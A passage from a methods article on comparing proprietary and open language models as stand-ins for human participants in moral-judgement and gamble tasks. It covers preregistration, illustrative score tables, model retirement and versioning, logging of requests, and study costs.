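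Some settings can't be the same for every model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and its recent models already rejected any temperature but the default. If model A is one of these, the lab can't set all four models to the same temperature. Instead, it uses each maker's default and tests three wordings of the prompt with each of two orders of the answer options. Each model answers each item five times in each of these six configurations, or 30 times in all.

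The lab also adds an item with an obvious answer, a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a guaranteed $5. If a model seems to prefer the $5, the analysis code has probably swapped the options. *Probable but Not Valid* recommends a check like this, which would have caught the earlier audit's mistake in scoring negatively worded questions.

### A plan written before the results

Before the test, the lab preregisters its tasks, configurations, measures, and rules for refusals and ties. Cummins suggests that a preregistration should separate trying out configurations from making the final choice, and should list the rejected configurations. The lab tries 12 wordings on the 20 practice tasks and keeps the three with the best average over all four models, because picking the wordings that suited model A would give A an advantage.

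*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how such a plan can prevent a mistake. The study's preregistration listed 28 questions but set six aside because the prompts contained each respondent's earlier answers to them. All three models repeated those answers. Including the six questions would have raised most of the correlations for the model without extra training and turned one failed test, on the variance of the answers, into a pass. Another question with the same problem was included in the main set, but removing it changed no conclusion.

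Almaatouq and colleagues point out that preregistration makes a single finding more reliable without making different experiments comparable. Preregistered plans also change once data arrive. *Probable but Not Valid* wasn't preregistered, but it labels the analyses added after the first results as exploratory. The lab can do the same with anything it adds later.

### A report to replace the leaderboard

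The lab compares the models with the human ceiling and with a regression, fitted to the practice tasks, that predicts people's answers from the listed features and the amounts at stake. The regression doesn't use the stories, so a chat model that does no better than it adds nothing for that type of task.

The lab calculates its margins of error from how much the gap between two models varies across tasks, so the margins apply to new tasks of the same four types but not to other kinds of experiment.

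All the figures in the next two tables are invented. The first table gives each model's average correlation with human responses. An asterisk marks the best model in each column and every model whose gap from the best could be zero.

| Source | Sacrifice dilemmas | Blame | Gains only | Possible losses | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary A | 0.74* | 0.70* | 0.55* | 0.41 | 0.60* |
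| Proprietary B | 0.69* | 0.67* | 0.58* | 0.50 | 0.61* |
| Open C | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57* | 0.63* | 0.60* |
| Open D | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Regression | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Human ceiling | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 95% margin for a gap | ±0.08 | ±0.08 | ±0.08 | ±0.08 | ±0.04 |

The margins assume that the gap between any two models has a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks. A real report would give each pair its own interval. On the sacrifice dilemmas, for example, A leads C by 0.12, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.20. An asterisk means only that these tasks can't separate the models, not that the models are equally good.

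The second table shows the average score when the lab leaves out one type of task.

| Type left out | A | B | C | D | Tied for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice dilemmas | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 | A, B, C |
| Blame | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.45 | A, B, C |
| Gains only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.45 | A, B, C |
| Possible losses | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.47 | A, B |

The lab can describe how the models compare on each type of task, which a leaderboard with B first at 0.61 would leave out. A and B match people better than C on moral judgement, and C matches them best on gambles with possible losses. On gambles with only gains, the regression does as well as any model, so the lab doesn't need a model for those. D has the lowest score on every type.

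With 24 comparisons between pairs of models within a type, chance could easily produce one apparent difference. But chance is unlikely to explain C's lead over A on possible losses, because that lead, 0.22, is more than five times its standard error.

The lab also reports whether this pattern holds with stated percentages, and how the models did on the famous experiments. If A scores 0.85 on famous dilemmas and C scores 0.64, A's lead is 0.21 on those but 0.12 on new ones. A benchmark of published experiments would therefore make A look better than it is for new research.

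The report should also describe how the lab ran the models. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural research with language models, provides a standard format for these details. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reprints the checklist. Researchers fill in each item briefly, mark the ones that don't apply, and complete separate sections if they used different models for different purposes.

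### When a model changes or disappears

The company behind a proprietary model can withdraw it. In October 2025, the month SimBench came out, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the benchmark's top scorer, and it did so on 19 February 2026. Requests for the model through Anthropic's own service now fail, so nobody can repeat the winning result there. Anthropic acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date.

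Replacing a retired model with its successor can change the result. *Probable but Not Valid* compared successive releases in ten product lines on the Lithuanian employee survey. In eight lines, the newest release scored lower than the most recent release in the earlier audit. The drop was larger than the noise in five of those lines, and no line showed a gain larger than the noise.

| Product line | Earlier release | Newest release |
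|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8, 0.74 | 5.5, 0.61 |
| GLM | 5.2, 0.64 | 5.3, 0.70 |

Claude Opus leads GLM by 0.10 with the earlier releases, but GLM leads by 0.09 with the newest. Both leads are only slightly larger than the typical margin in this study, about 0.08. Claude's score drops by 0.13 between releases, but by only 0.02 when the indirect effect, the noisiest part of the score, is left out. The study therefore gives researchers good reason to test each version separately, but it is weak evidence that newer models are less like people.

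A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) tested for this by running its experiment in April 2024 and again in October. GPT-4's average answer was 19.00 both times, with no variation in either run. This is some evidence that the model was stable, but the test could miss a small change in a model that always gives the same answer.

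The lab should therefore save every request and response in full, with the date, the settings and the exact model version that the service reports. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) released enough data for others to recalculate the scores, but not the complete requests and responses. For some calls, it had no record of which version the service had used. An answer is hard to interpret without these details. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), which turns human study protocols into reusable programs, makes the same point about the configuration and context behind each simulated answer.

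Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If A is a Claude model, the lab can run the old and new versions side by side during that time. It should keep a few tasks unpublished so that the new version can't have learned the human answers from the lab's own paper.

Open weights make a rerun much easier. The lab can store the files for C and D and use them years later, whatever their makers do. It still has to record the software, any compression and the name of any outside company that hosts the model. *Probable but Not Valid* used a different host for its newer open models than for its older ones, and lists this as a limitation. Open weights can also allow a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, which *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, recommends.

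### The cost, and what a small lab can drop

The full design needs about 146,000 requests:

| Part of the study | Requests |
|---|---|
| Trying out 12 prompts on the practice tasks | 48,000 |
| Repeated answers on the test tasks | 72,000 |
| Stated percentages on the test tasks | 14,400 |
| Famous experiments | 12,000 |

In *Probable but Not Valid*, about 1,100 requests to 11 new models cost $15.05, or 1.4 cents each. At that price, the lab's requests would cost about $2,000. They are shorter than the paper's, which should lower the cost, but long reasoning would raise it. Paying each participant $4 would add another $4,000 for the human data.

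Salaries probably cost much more than data collection. Wu and colleagues needed about an hour to convert each existing experiment, so writing 80 new ones would take at least two weeks of work. Almaatouq and colleagues assume that a typical experimental paper costs about $100,000 in labour and only $1,000 in data collection. Judging by these rough figures, cutting the number of participants often saves little of the total. Almaatouq and colleagues also argue that small labs can share software and materials once somebody has built them.

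A small lab gives up the least by asking a narrower question. If it studies only gambles with possible losses, it needs 20 tasks instead of 80 and 250 people instead of 1,000. The margin for that type of task stays at 0.08, but the lab can no longer draw conclusions about moral judgement.

The lab can also ask for fewer repeated answers. Two answers per configuration would still give 12 per item, and in CogGym one open model's text score hardly changed between five runs and 50. The lab could also ask for stated percentages on only a third of the tasks, which is enough to detect a large reversal.

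Cutting the number of tasks within each type does much more harm. With five test tasks per type instead of 15, the margin would grow from 0.08 to about 0.19. The lab could still tell that C beats A on possible losses, but not that A beats C on moral judgement.

Reusing published human data would save the $4,000, but the lab would lose its protection against models that have memorized the results. It would be better to use published data for the practice tasks and collect new human answers for the test. The preregistration, the regression and the saved requests cost almost nothing, so even a small lab should keep them.
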